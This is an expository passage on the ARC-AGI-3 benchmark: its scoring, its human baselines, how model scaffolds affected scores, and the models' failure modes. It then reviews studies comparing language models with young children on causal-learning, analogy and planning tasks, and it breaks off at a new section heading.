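Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or what counts as winning. The prompt for language models states only that this is a game, that the goal is to win, and that the reply should end with an action and will carry over to the next turn. In a game code-named cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects and the aim, which is to reproduce a pattern in the top-left corner.

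The first level of each game is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with the old ones. In ar25, for example, the player first has to notice that pieces move in mirror image. On the next level, the player has to notice that the mirror's axis can move too.

### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because blind trial and error uses many and a player who has understood the game uses few. If people need $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the level score is

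$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Suppose people need 10 actions and the model needs 100. The ratio is 0.1, and its square is 0.01, so the model gets 1%. It would get 25% with 20 actions and 100% with 10. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* uses the same examples. The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a model loses no points for reasoning at length.

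The 1% case can't occur in the official test. To save money, ARC Prize ends a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The model in the example would have to stop after 50 actions and would score zero.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. Suppose a model finishes only the first two of five levels. If it matches people on the first and uses twice as many actions as they do on the second, its level scores are 1 and 0.25, and its game score is $(1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25)/15$, or 10%. Scores for unfinished games are also capped. A model that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it uses. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

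### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco and paid them extra for each game they solved. Participants had one attempt at each game. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, about ten people per game. ARC Prize considered only games that at least two people had completed.

The baseline changed after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was originally the second-best of ten players, and that no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in April the foundation switched to the median player among those who completed the level, and raised the cap to 115%. Under the original rules, an unlucky early choice on at least one level had put the second-best player's count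 out of reach, and a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still couldn't score 100%.

ARC Prize estimated that the new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point. All four models scored below 1% both at launch and in the April version of the technical report. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.25% to 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 0.37% to 0.40%, Grok 4.20 from zero to 0.10%, and GPT-5.4 from 0.26% to 0.20%. The new rules can only raise a score, so GPT-5.4's small drop must have some other cause, such as a fresh run or rounding.

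ARC Prize contrasted this with its finding that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person completes them all. The foundation's figures for the 25 public games total 342 attempts, and players completed every level in 145 (42%) of them. In the hardest game, bp35, 2 of 14 players did so. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 objected that the metric guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything lower.

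The complaint about the slogan is fair, but the gap in March was real. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

The next models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize went through 160 recorded runs to find out why, and published its analysis in May as *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

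Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip the container in paint. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 confused ls20, a game about combining keys, with the arcade game Breakout and wasted actions testing ideas from Breakout.

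Winning a level didn't necessarily help with the next one. In ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. It finished the game with a score of 2.04%, while clearing just the first of the seven levels at the human pace is worth about 3.6%.

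ARC Prize observed that Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In ar25, it identified the mirror effect but then went on to consider whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

The evidence for these diagnoses is indirect for GPT-5.5. The model did not return its reasoning in the official runs, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that asked for fuller explanations, and it may have played differently there. AI coding agents first reviewed the recordings, and a person then checked their findings.

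### What the scaffold threw away

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and OpenAI suspected that something other than the model was lowering the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official scaffold.

After every action, the scaffold kept the model's visible reply but discarded its private reasoning. Suppose the model works out that two blocks move in mirror image and plans to press up, up and left. After the first press, it can see that it pressed up, along with any brief note it wrote, but it has lost the rest of the plan and the reasoning behind it. The 8-puzzle experiment imposed the same handicap by asking for one move at a time. This loss may also partly explain why GPT-5.5 tended to reopen settled questions.

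The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most about 42 grids fit. People take about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game alone. By the end of that level, a model that received every grid would have lost its record of the earlier levels, where it was supposed to learn the rules.

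OpenAI changed both features, keeping the private reasoning in the conversation and using compaction to summarize old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither change gave Sol any information about the games. OpenAI reports the score only for both changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

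The 38.3% is not directly comparable with Sol's official 7.8%, which comes from the 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its later testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's two scores with the official scaffold are consistent with the technical report's description.

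### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the original design the Standard harness and the new one the Provider Adapter. Combined with OpenAI's description from July, the difference looks like this:

| Stage | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Before a move | The program sends the current grid and the visible record of play | The program also sends the hidden reasoning from earlier moves |
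| During a move | The model reasons privately, then writes a visible reply with an action | The same |
| After a move | The program keeps the visible reply, including any notes, and discards the hidden reasoning | The program keeps both, although ARC Prize can't read the hidden part |
| When the record gets too long | The program deletes the oldest messages | A summary replaces older material |

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. Costs are in US dollars for the whole set, rounded to the nearest hundred.

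| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26,100 | 17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37,300 | 18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40,700 | 18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48,100 | 19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38,200 | 21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49,800 | 23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Most of the differences between its scores are smaller than 1.8 points, the value of one game out of 55. With the Standard scaffold, more reasoning generally helped a lot, except that "none" scored twice as high as "low".

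ARC Prize doesn't explain this exception. A plausible reason is that Astra, with its private reasoning turned off, did its thinking in the visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. At "low", it would have thought briefly in private and then lost the result. "None" was also the most expensive Standard run, which fits this explanation, though longer games could also have raised the cost. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so part of the difference may be chance.

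The bottom row also suggests that preserved reasoning doesn't explain everything. If "none" really turns private reasoning off, the Provider Adapter had no reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain must have come from compaction or some other detail of the scaffold. Preserved reasoning may well matter more at higher settings, but nobody has published a test of Astra that changes one feature at a time.

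### How Astra played

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

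This is strong evidence of learning through interaction. Random play almost never wins the later levels, and a model that was still guessing couldn't finish them in half the usual number of actions. The baseline is also demanding in that it excludes everyone who failed to complete the level.

The score measures efficiency only by the number of actions, though. The best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra could also work through many possible moves in its reasoning before making one, without lowering its score.

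Astra's visible notes give some idea of how it kept track of a game. It invented a shorthand for each game, which ARC Prize found denser and more precise than other models' notes. In s5i5, where the player adjusts the lengths of coloured mechanisms, Astra wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 are colours. Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", recorded where to click to rotate something. In wa30, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn number, the player's position and direction, and what the player was carrying.

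In a separate test, ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets the model write and run code. Astra built a small set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and a fourth that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these runs as a measure of the model and its tools together.

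Gary Marcus, who had concluded in 2020 that GPT-3 knew nothing about the world, saw Astra's notes as vindicating his long campaign for symbolic world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive but said the key question was how robust this ability is. The games can't show how robust it is, because each follows fixed rules that a short note can capture.

### Which score measures the model?

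ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should be able to solve the games through the plain interface, deciding for itself what to write down. The Standard scaffold also treats every company's model alike. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues for using it to compare models. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different scaffolds. On the same scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement.

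OpenAI argues that a test should use the same settings as OpenAI's customers. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its own products, so removing it puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports only the 99.9% score and describes the benchmark as saturated.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and created the benchmark, accepted part of OpenAI's argument in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and costs.

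ARC Prize objects that purpose-built scaffolds measure the designer's intelligence. Its technical report gives the example of a scaffold from Duke University that lets a model search its history with code. The scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, but left it at 0% on another game, bp35. ARC Prize concluded that such scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games. But ARC Prize also says the designers had worked with three other games, so the success on tr87 looks like transfer to a new one.

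ARC Prize also took the result as proof that reading the grid isn't what limits models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) instead argues that the scores depend on perception, not planning. The Duke result doesn't rule this out, since code can help a model both read a grid and search its history.

The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter contains no hints about the games, so the 37-point difference between Astra's best scores reflects an ability that the model already had but the Standard scaffold obscured. The Standard score has the advantage of a common interface when comparing companies, but it favours models that write good visible notes.

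Better scaffolding alone can't account for the gap between Sol's and Astra's results, whichever of the two scaffolds is used. Sol reached 38.3% with its reasoning preserved and Astra reached 99.9%, although they played different games.

### What ARC Prize does not claim

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and repeated this after Astra's result. The games are small and deterministic, and each has a definite goal, whereas real work is often open-ended.

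The foundation also accepts that some of the semi-private games could leak, because testing a commercial model means sending them to the company that runs it. It requires the companies not to retain the data. It is harder to prevent models from being trained on imitations of the games. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code, although the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC Prize reports nothing similar for Astra, but outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data.

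### Later models and smaller ones

Astra's score was soon matched. ARC Prize's *Results* lists each model's best score up to 20 November but does not name the scaffold. The later Standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The table's 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's list and was probably obtained with the Provider Adapter.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard | Reasoning preserved |
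|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games, OpenAI's test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Which company's model is ahead depends on the scaffold. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard scaffold but trails it by about two when reasoning is preserved. The Standard scaffold still separates the leading models, while their scores with reasoning preserved are close to the maximum.

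Much smaller systems have also improved, with scaffolds built for the games. ARC Prize's 2026 competition required entries to run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with a score of 72.56%. In an earlier round, the team had found that its model performed worse with hand-crafted tools and better when left to improvise with code.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tried a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files that remained available after its context filled up. The model was not trained on the test games, so anything the agent learned about a particular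 game had to be in its context or its files. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices working together rather than to any single component.

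## Experiments that compare language models with children

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 came from adults, who had decades of experience with machines and puzzles. Young children have much less experience, but they constantly learn how new things work, often by playing with them. Developmental psychologists measure this learning by giving children simple instructions and unfamiliar objects, and researchers have adapted some of these tasks for language models.

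### The blicket detector

One of the best-known tasks is the blicket detector, which the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. A machine lights up when objects called "blickets" are placed on it, and the child has to work out which objects are blickets. The word is invented, so children can't rely on having heard it before.

The machine can follow either of two rules. Under the "or" rule, any one blicket turns it on. Under the "and" rule, it turns on only when all the blickets are on it together.

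Suppose there are three objects and the machine needs A and B together. At the start, 11 explanations are possible. The machine may respond to a single object (three possibilities), or to two or three objects joined by "or" (four) or by "and" (four). Three tests are enough to find the right one:

| Objects on the machine | Light | Explanations that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Off | 7: B; C; B or C; A and B; A and C; B and C; all three together |
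| B | Off | 5: C; A and B; A and C; B and C; all three together |
| A and B | On | 1: A and B |

A player who considered only single objects would conclude after the second test that C is the blicket and might stop there with the wrong answer.

Researchers measure how informative a test is by its information gain, $\log_2(N_{t-1}/N_t)$, where $N_{t-1}$ and $N_t$ are the numbers of explanations left before and after test $t$. The information gains of the three tests above are 0.65, 0.49 and 2.32 bits.

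*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the task into a text game. The opening text describes a room with a machine and some numbered objects. The model writes a command to put one object on the machine or take one off, and the program reports whether the light is on. When the model stops or runs out of steps, it is shown the full record and must answer whether each object is a blicket.

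In one recorded game, the machine needed both objects 1 and 2 to light up. The player added objects 0, 1 and 2 in turn, and the light came on when object 2 was added. It stayed on when the player removed object 0 and went off when the player removed object 1. Those five moves ruled out every other explanation, but the player made five more before stopping.

### How young children explore

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a virtual blicket machine that children and computer programs could use. They tested 85 children aged four and five at a science museum. Each child first watched a video of two machines. For some children, the video suggested that one machine followed the "or" rule and the other the "and" rule. For the rest, the evidence was ambiguous. The children then played with a new machine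 and three new objects for as long as they liked.

| Evidence in the video | Rule of the new machine | Children | Average number of tests | Different combinations tried (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | And | 22 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| Both rules | Or | 23 | 15.4 | 5.4 |
| Ambiguous | And | 20 | 12.2 | 3.9 |
| Ambiguous | Or | 20 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

The children made the machine light up in less than 25 seconds on average but kept playing for about three minutes, so lighting it was not their only goal. Children who had seen both rules tried more combinations.

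Afterwards, the children were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, although they made mistakes. Kosoy and colleagues didn't ask them to name the rule, because children of this age struggle to answer such a question meaningfully. The experiment therefore shows that young children explore actively and learn something from it, but not how often they find the complete solution.

### LaMDA and the classic experiments

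In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) converted 12 classic experiments into text for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights. They described the scene when the original experiment used a puppet show, and asked LaMDA which of two things it preferred when the original measured which one a baby looked at. They ran each experiment ten times and scored the answers from 0 (irrelevant, or wrong on a control question) to 5 (as good as a child's).

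LaMDA's training text included papers about these experiments, and the model cited those papers in early trials. The researchers therefore changed names and details, for example replacing "Blicket" with "Zerpda".

| Area | Average score (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Social and moral understanding | 4.33 |
| Perception | 2.91 |
| Understanding other people's beliefs | 2.86 |
| Causal reasoning | 1.34 |

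In one causal task, LaMDA had to work out how a machine's gears affected one another. It scored 3.42 when one gear pushed the other, but 2.02 when both had to push together. On the blicket tasks it scored about 1 or less, and it once identified the Zerpda as a bright blue wig.

Kosoy and colleagues suggested that language may be enough to learn about helping and harming, while causal reasoning may require acting in the world. But LaMDA relied mainly on text prediction and, unlike GPT-4, had no reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers considered this an advantage because such feedback might have removed revealing mistakes. It also means that a reply about a wig may show that LaMDA was continuing a strange conversation rather than trying to solve the problem. The scores are now out of date, and they give little indication of what better elicitation could have achieved even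 then.

### Imitation and innovation

*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) offers a broader theory of what such results mean. It argues that a language model is a technology for passing on what people already know, like writing, print and libraries, and that it is a mistake to think of it as an intelligent agent. Children also imitate, but they test their ideas against the world and change them when the evidence contradicts them. On this view, a model trained on text should do well when the answer is a familiar association and badly when the model has to discover something.

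Their tool experiment tested this prediction. One question was how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most obviously associated with a compass but is useless here, while the teapot's round base is easy to trace. In a separate "imitation" task, participants only had to say which object went best with the compass.

The 42 children, aged three to seven, chose the expected companion 88.4% of the time and the useful substitute 85.2% of the time. The 30 adults scored 84.9% and 95.7%. Love's *Innovative three-year-olds expose the limits of AI chatbots* reports results for the five models in the published version, which included GPT-4. Their scores on the substitute task ranged from about 8% for text-davinci-003, a relative of GPT-3, to 76% for the best model.

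Guessing among the three options would score 33%. The worst model scored below that because it systematically chose the wrong object, which is good evidence that it relied on association. The best model's result is much weaker support for the theory, since it scored only about nine points below the children.

Yiu and colleagues also gave several models, including versions of GPT and LaMDA, written records of the tests children had run on the blicket machine. The models had difficulty working out the rule. This shows a weakness in drawing conclusions from evidence, but the models had no chance to choose their own tests.

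### Language agents that choose their own tests

GX-Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and other models of the time in games with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. They let the models take up to 32 steps and tried several prompts, including chain of thought and ReAct. A program that always chose the most informative action solved every game.

Every model did worse with eight objects than with four, and usually worse under the "and" rule than under the "or" rule. The researchers counted each set of objects under each rule as a separate explanation, which gives $2^{N+1}$ explanations for $N$ objects, or 512 for eight. GPT-4o explored best, while DeepSeek-R1 sometimes eliminated explanations more slowly than a program that acted at random.

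GX-Chen and colleagues separated exploration from reasoning by giving the models records of the ideal player's tests. All the models did better under the "and" rule with these records, so poor exploration had caused some of the failures. Only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse with "and" than with "or". DeepSeek-R1 could evidently reason well from good evidence, though it was bad at collecting that evidence itself. Similarly, the Gemma model played bandit games well once a program had tried every button for it.

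The researchers then compared the models with published results for people. In one test, the participant first saw evidence that the machine followed the "and" rule, and then saw these results for new objects:

- A alone, tried three times: off
- B alone: off
- A and C: on
- A, B and C: on

Nobody tried C alone, so either C is enough or the machine needs A and C together. A participant who has learned the "and" rule should call A a blicket. Four-year-olds tended to do so, while adults and most of the models tended not to.

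GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned this preference from text written by adults. That is possible, but the similarity alone doesn't establish it, because any learner that preferred simple explanations would make the same error.

They also found that the models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner under the "or" rule, whereas children explored about equally under both rules. They see the models' behaviour as biased because the ideal player needed a similar number of actions for each rule. The evidence about children is weaker, since the number of tests varied so much between children that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the rules.

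### Keeping unlikely explanations in play

GX-Chen and colleagues improved exploration without changing the weights. Their scaffold works as follows:

1. Ask the model for possible explanations and discard duplicates.
2. Treat the remaining explanations as equally likely.
3. Ask the model for an action that would eliminate as many of them as possible.
4. Carry out the action, remove the explanations that the result contradicts, and repeat.

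The second step matters most, because a model that assigns a much higher probability to "or" than to "and" has little reason to test "and" unless both are listed with equal weight. When the agents started with enough different explanations, they explored better, answered more questions correctly and did equally well under both rules.

This looks like successful elicitation, because the explanations came from the model. The scaffold brought up possibilities that the model could already describe but wouldn't have pursued. The scaffold also kept the list, which counts as help from the program. The method would be harder to apply where nobody can write down a reasonably complete set of explanations.

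*Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines a related weakness, confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence that fits what one already believes. The model alternates between stating a guess and choosing a test for 45 turns, and the paper compares how many tests are incompatible with the current guess with how many are compatible. In the three-object example, if someone suspects C after the first two tests, trying C is a compatible test, and trying A and B without C is an incompatible one.

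### GPT-5 and adults on the same machine

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including both GX-Chen and Gopnik, tested newer models in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, published in June 2026. The test used four objects, two of which were blickets, renamed "nexioms". A solution counted only if the player identified exactly the right objects and the right rule, which a random guess would do about 3% of the time. Each adult played once, while each model played 24 games per rule.

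| Player | Solved under the "and" rule | Solved under the "or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

Under the "and" rule, GPT-5 succeeded 92% of the time, compared with an average of 67% for adults. In the games it won, it needed 10.4 tests on average, while successful adults needed 11.2. GPT-5 can clearly solve this kind of task by experiment, but its 24 games are weaker evidence than 24 separate problems would be, because they used only six arrangements of blickets, each repeated four times at a temperature of zero.

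Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the top human players still did better than GPT-5. But they define top players as people who found the complete solution, which guarantees that group a perfect score.

The adults' results also give some reason to doubt that people lose a childhood talent for "and" rules. Earlier studies had mostly shown adults a fixed set of results. In this study, adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time under the "and" rule, compared with 45% for adults who watched someone else's tests. Part of the apparent bias in adults, and of the adult-like bias in models, may therefore come from giving adults evidence they didn't choose.

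The study didn't include children. Its results set GPT-5 against adults, not against the four-year-olds who did well in the earlier experiments.

### Analogies and pictures

Children have kept their advantage over models longer in tasks that depend on pictures. In *KiVA*, Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) tested 42 children aged three to five, 250 adults and four models, including GPT-4V and o1. Each problem showed an everyday object before and after a change in colour, size, number or orientation. Participants had to say which of these had changed, then how it had changed, and then choose the picture that showed the same change to a new object.

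The models did fairly well on the first question and worse at each later stage, while the children did well at all three. The strongest model, o1, did worse than the children on changes in number and on mirror reflections. In the hardest categories, models often chose the wrong picture even after the researchers told them the rule, so at least some of their difficulty was in applying the rule rather than finding it.

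Yiu and colleagues tried asking the models for code describing each change, two rounds of reflection and step-by-step instructions, and tried giving them two solved examples. None of these methods improved the scores. This makes bad prompting a less likely explanation, though another prompt might still have worked. KiVA's model scores are also out of date, since o1 and GPT-4V are several generations old.

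Language models have also struggled with analogies that don't use pictures. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) used puzzles such as this: if "a b c" becomes "a b d", what does "i j k" become? They then moved the puzzles to the Greek alphabet and to a made-up list of symbols. Eight-year-olds transferred the rule to the new symbols better than the models did, a result the University of Amsterdam reported in *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025). The design resembles an obfuscated planning task, and newer models handle obfuscated Blocksworld well, so this weakness may have shrunk.

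*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest comparison for more recent models. It used answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, sentences, other people's beliefs, visual patterns and mental rotation (imagining how a shape would look if turned). The models included GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and many open models.

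Children didn't all answer the same questions, because the test chose harder ones for those who were doing well. The researchers therefore estimated each child's ability $\theta$ and each question's difficulty $\delta$. In its simplest form, their model gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}$$

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The full version of the model also allows for guessing. The researchers could use the estimates of ability and difficulty to predict how the children would have done on questions they never saw.

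In one part of the analysis, GPT-5.3 answered every mathematics question correctly. But every model scored close to chance on mental rotation, and even the commercial models didn't score high on visual patterns. No single age describes a model, because a model can be better than most 12-year-olds at arithmetic and still score near chance on mental rotation.

Tan and colleagues also found that, in mathematics and sentence understanding, small models made errors resembling those of less able children, and large models made errors resembling those of more able children. But the resemblance was limited. Compared with the models, children found addition relatively easy and fractions relatively hard, while counting objects in a picture was hardest for the models.

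The choice of prompt could change small models' scores a lot. One Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights scored between 27.9% and 57.0% in mathematics depending on the prompt, but its score on mental rotation, where guessing gives 50%, stayed between 59% and 60%. Tan and colleagues used one simple prompt for all the main tests, so some models could probably have scored higher on some tasks with other prompts.

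In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness using 388 visual questions on tasks such as tracing lines and recognising shapes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, below six-year-olds, while adults scored 94.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. GPT-6 Astra is newer than these models, but its trouble with the picture games in MindTopo suggests that the problem remains.

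### Planning with towers

Psychologists have traditionally tested children's planning with tower puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, the player has to move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore

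$$T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three discs and 1,023 with ten. Even the first move requires looking ahead, because the smallest disc has to go to the target peg if there are three discs and to the spare peg if there are two.

The Tower of London uses three coloured balls on pegs that hold one, two and three balls. The player has to turn one arrangement into another in as few moves as possible, and the tester can choose problems that need more or fewer moves.

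In tower tasks, young children often move a piece straight to its final place even if it will block a later move. In a 1981 experiment, David Klahr and Mary Robinson asked children to describe their whole solution to a version of the Tower of Hanoi before moving anything. Most five-year-olds could plan about four moves ahead, and many six-year-olds could plan about six. Children keep getting better at tower tasks through later childhood.

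Language models easily solve such short versions, at least in text, but early reasoning models failed on long ones. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped solving the Tower of Hanoi at around eight to ten discs. A child would never face a puzzle that needs hundreds of moves, so this failure doesn't show that the models plan worse than children. As with the Sokoban corridors, it may also reflect errors in long, repetitive output rather than an inability to look ahead.

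Success on the standard puzzle proves equally little, because many textbooks and programs contain the method for solving it. Tests on newly generated problems are more informative. Astra solved sliding puzzles that needed 40 or more moves, which is far beyond the tower problems that psychologists give to young children.

In *CogLM*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared language models with children more directly, using questions based on Jean Piaget's theory that children's thinking develops in four stages. They used 141 usable questionnaires from people aged 6 to 20 to convert test scores into ages. GPT-4's overall score corresponded to age 20, but planning was its weakest ability. After a correction for guessing, it scored 59.4% on planning, compared with 95.6% for adults and 6.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

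The planning questions were also easier than making a plan. In one, the participant had to choose from a list an order of activities in which fishing and yoga came before hiking, and taking photos came before yoga. Checking each option was enough to find the answer. GPT-4's scores are now only of historical interest, but they still show how converting test results to a single age can mislead. GPT-4 was given the "mind" of a 20-year-old even though it failed many questions that 20-year-olds find easy.

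### Can models discover?

The strong version of Gopnik's theory is that language models pass on existing knowledge and can't discover how an unfamiliar system works. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, December 2025) still described the causal learning of language models as very limited, citing studies from 2021 to 2024. Six months later, Gopnik helped publish GPT-5's results on the blicket machine, which are hard to reconcile with that description.

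A defender could reply that the blicket task is no longer new. Two decades of papers explain it, and a model's training data may have included advice to test objects one at a time and then in pairs. On this account, GPT-5 was still passing on human knowledge, even though the word "nexiom" was new.

That reply works less well for the newly invented games of ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline. OpenAI also reports that Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose answers can't have been in the training text.

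*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) makes a narrower criticism. It reviews earlier blicket studies and concludes that no system in them could revise its whole set of possible explanations when that set proved inadequate. GPT-5's success doesn't address this criticism, since the blicket machine never changed its rule. The later levels of ARC-AGI-3 come closer to testing this ability, because they add mechanics that the earlier levels gave no reason to expect.

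The theory remains plausible in a weaker form, in which imitating text may not be enough to produce a good explorer. LaMDA and GPT-3 learned almost entirely by predicting text. Reasoning models have also gone through reinforcement learning, which is closer to what Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik mean by testing ideas against the world. In the study by Samiei and colleagues, the DeepSeek reasoning model solved 32 of 48 games and the DeepSeek chat model solved 12, which fits this explanation. But the reasoning model also had more room to think before each move, which alone could have produced the difference.

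As of late 2026, no published study appears to have directly tested whether frontier models explore as well as children by giving both the same interactive task. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues built their virtual machine for such comparisons, but researchers have compared only older language models with children on the blicket task. LaMDA and its contemporaries only read records of the children's tests, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 played a separate text version.

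## What makes a comparison with children fair

Psychologists had trouble eliciting abilities from children long before anyone tried it with language models. A child who gives a wrong answer may lack the ability being tested or may have misunderstood what the adult wanted. The best-known example is a test of whether children understand number.

### Piaget's counters and the naughty teddy

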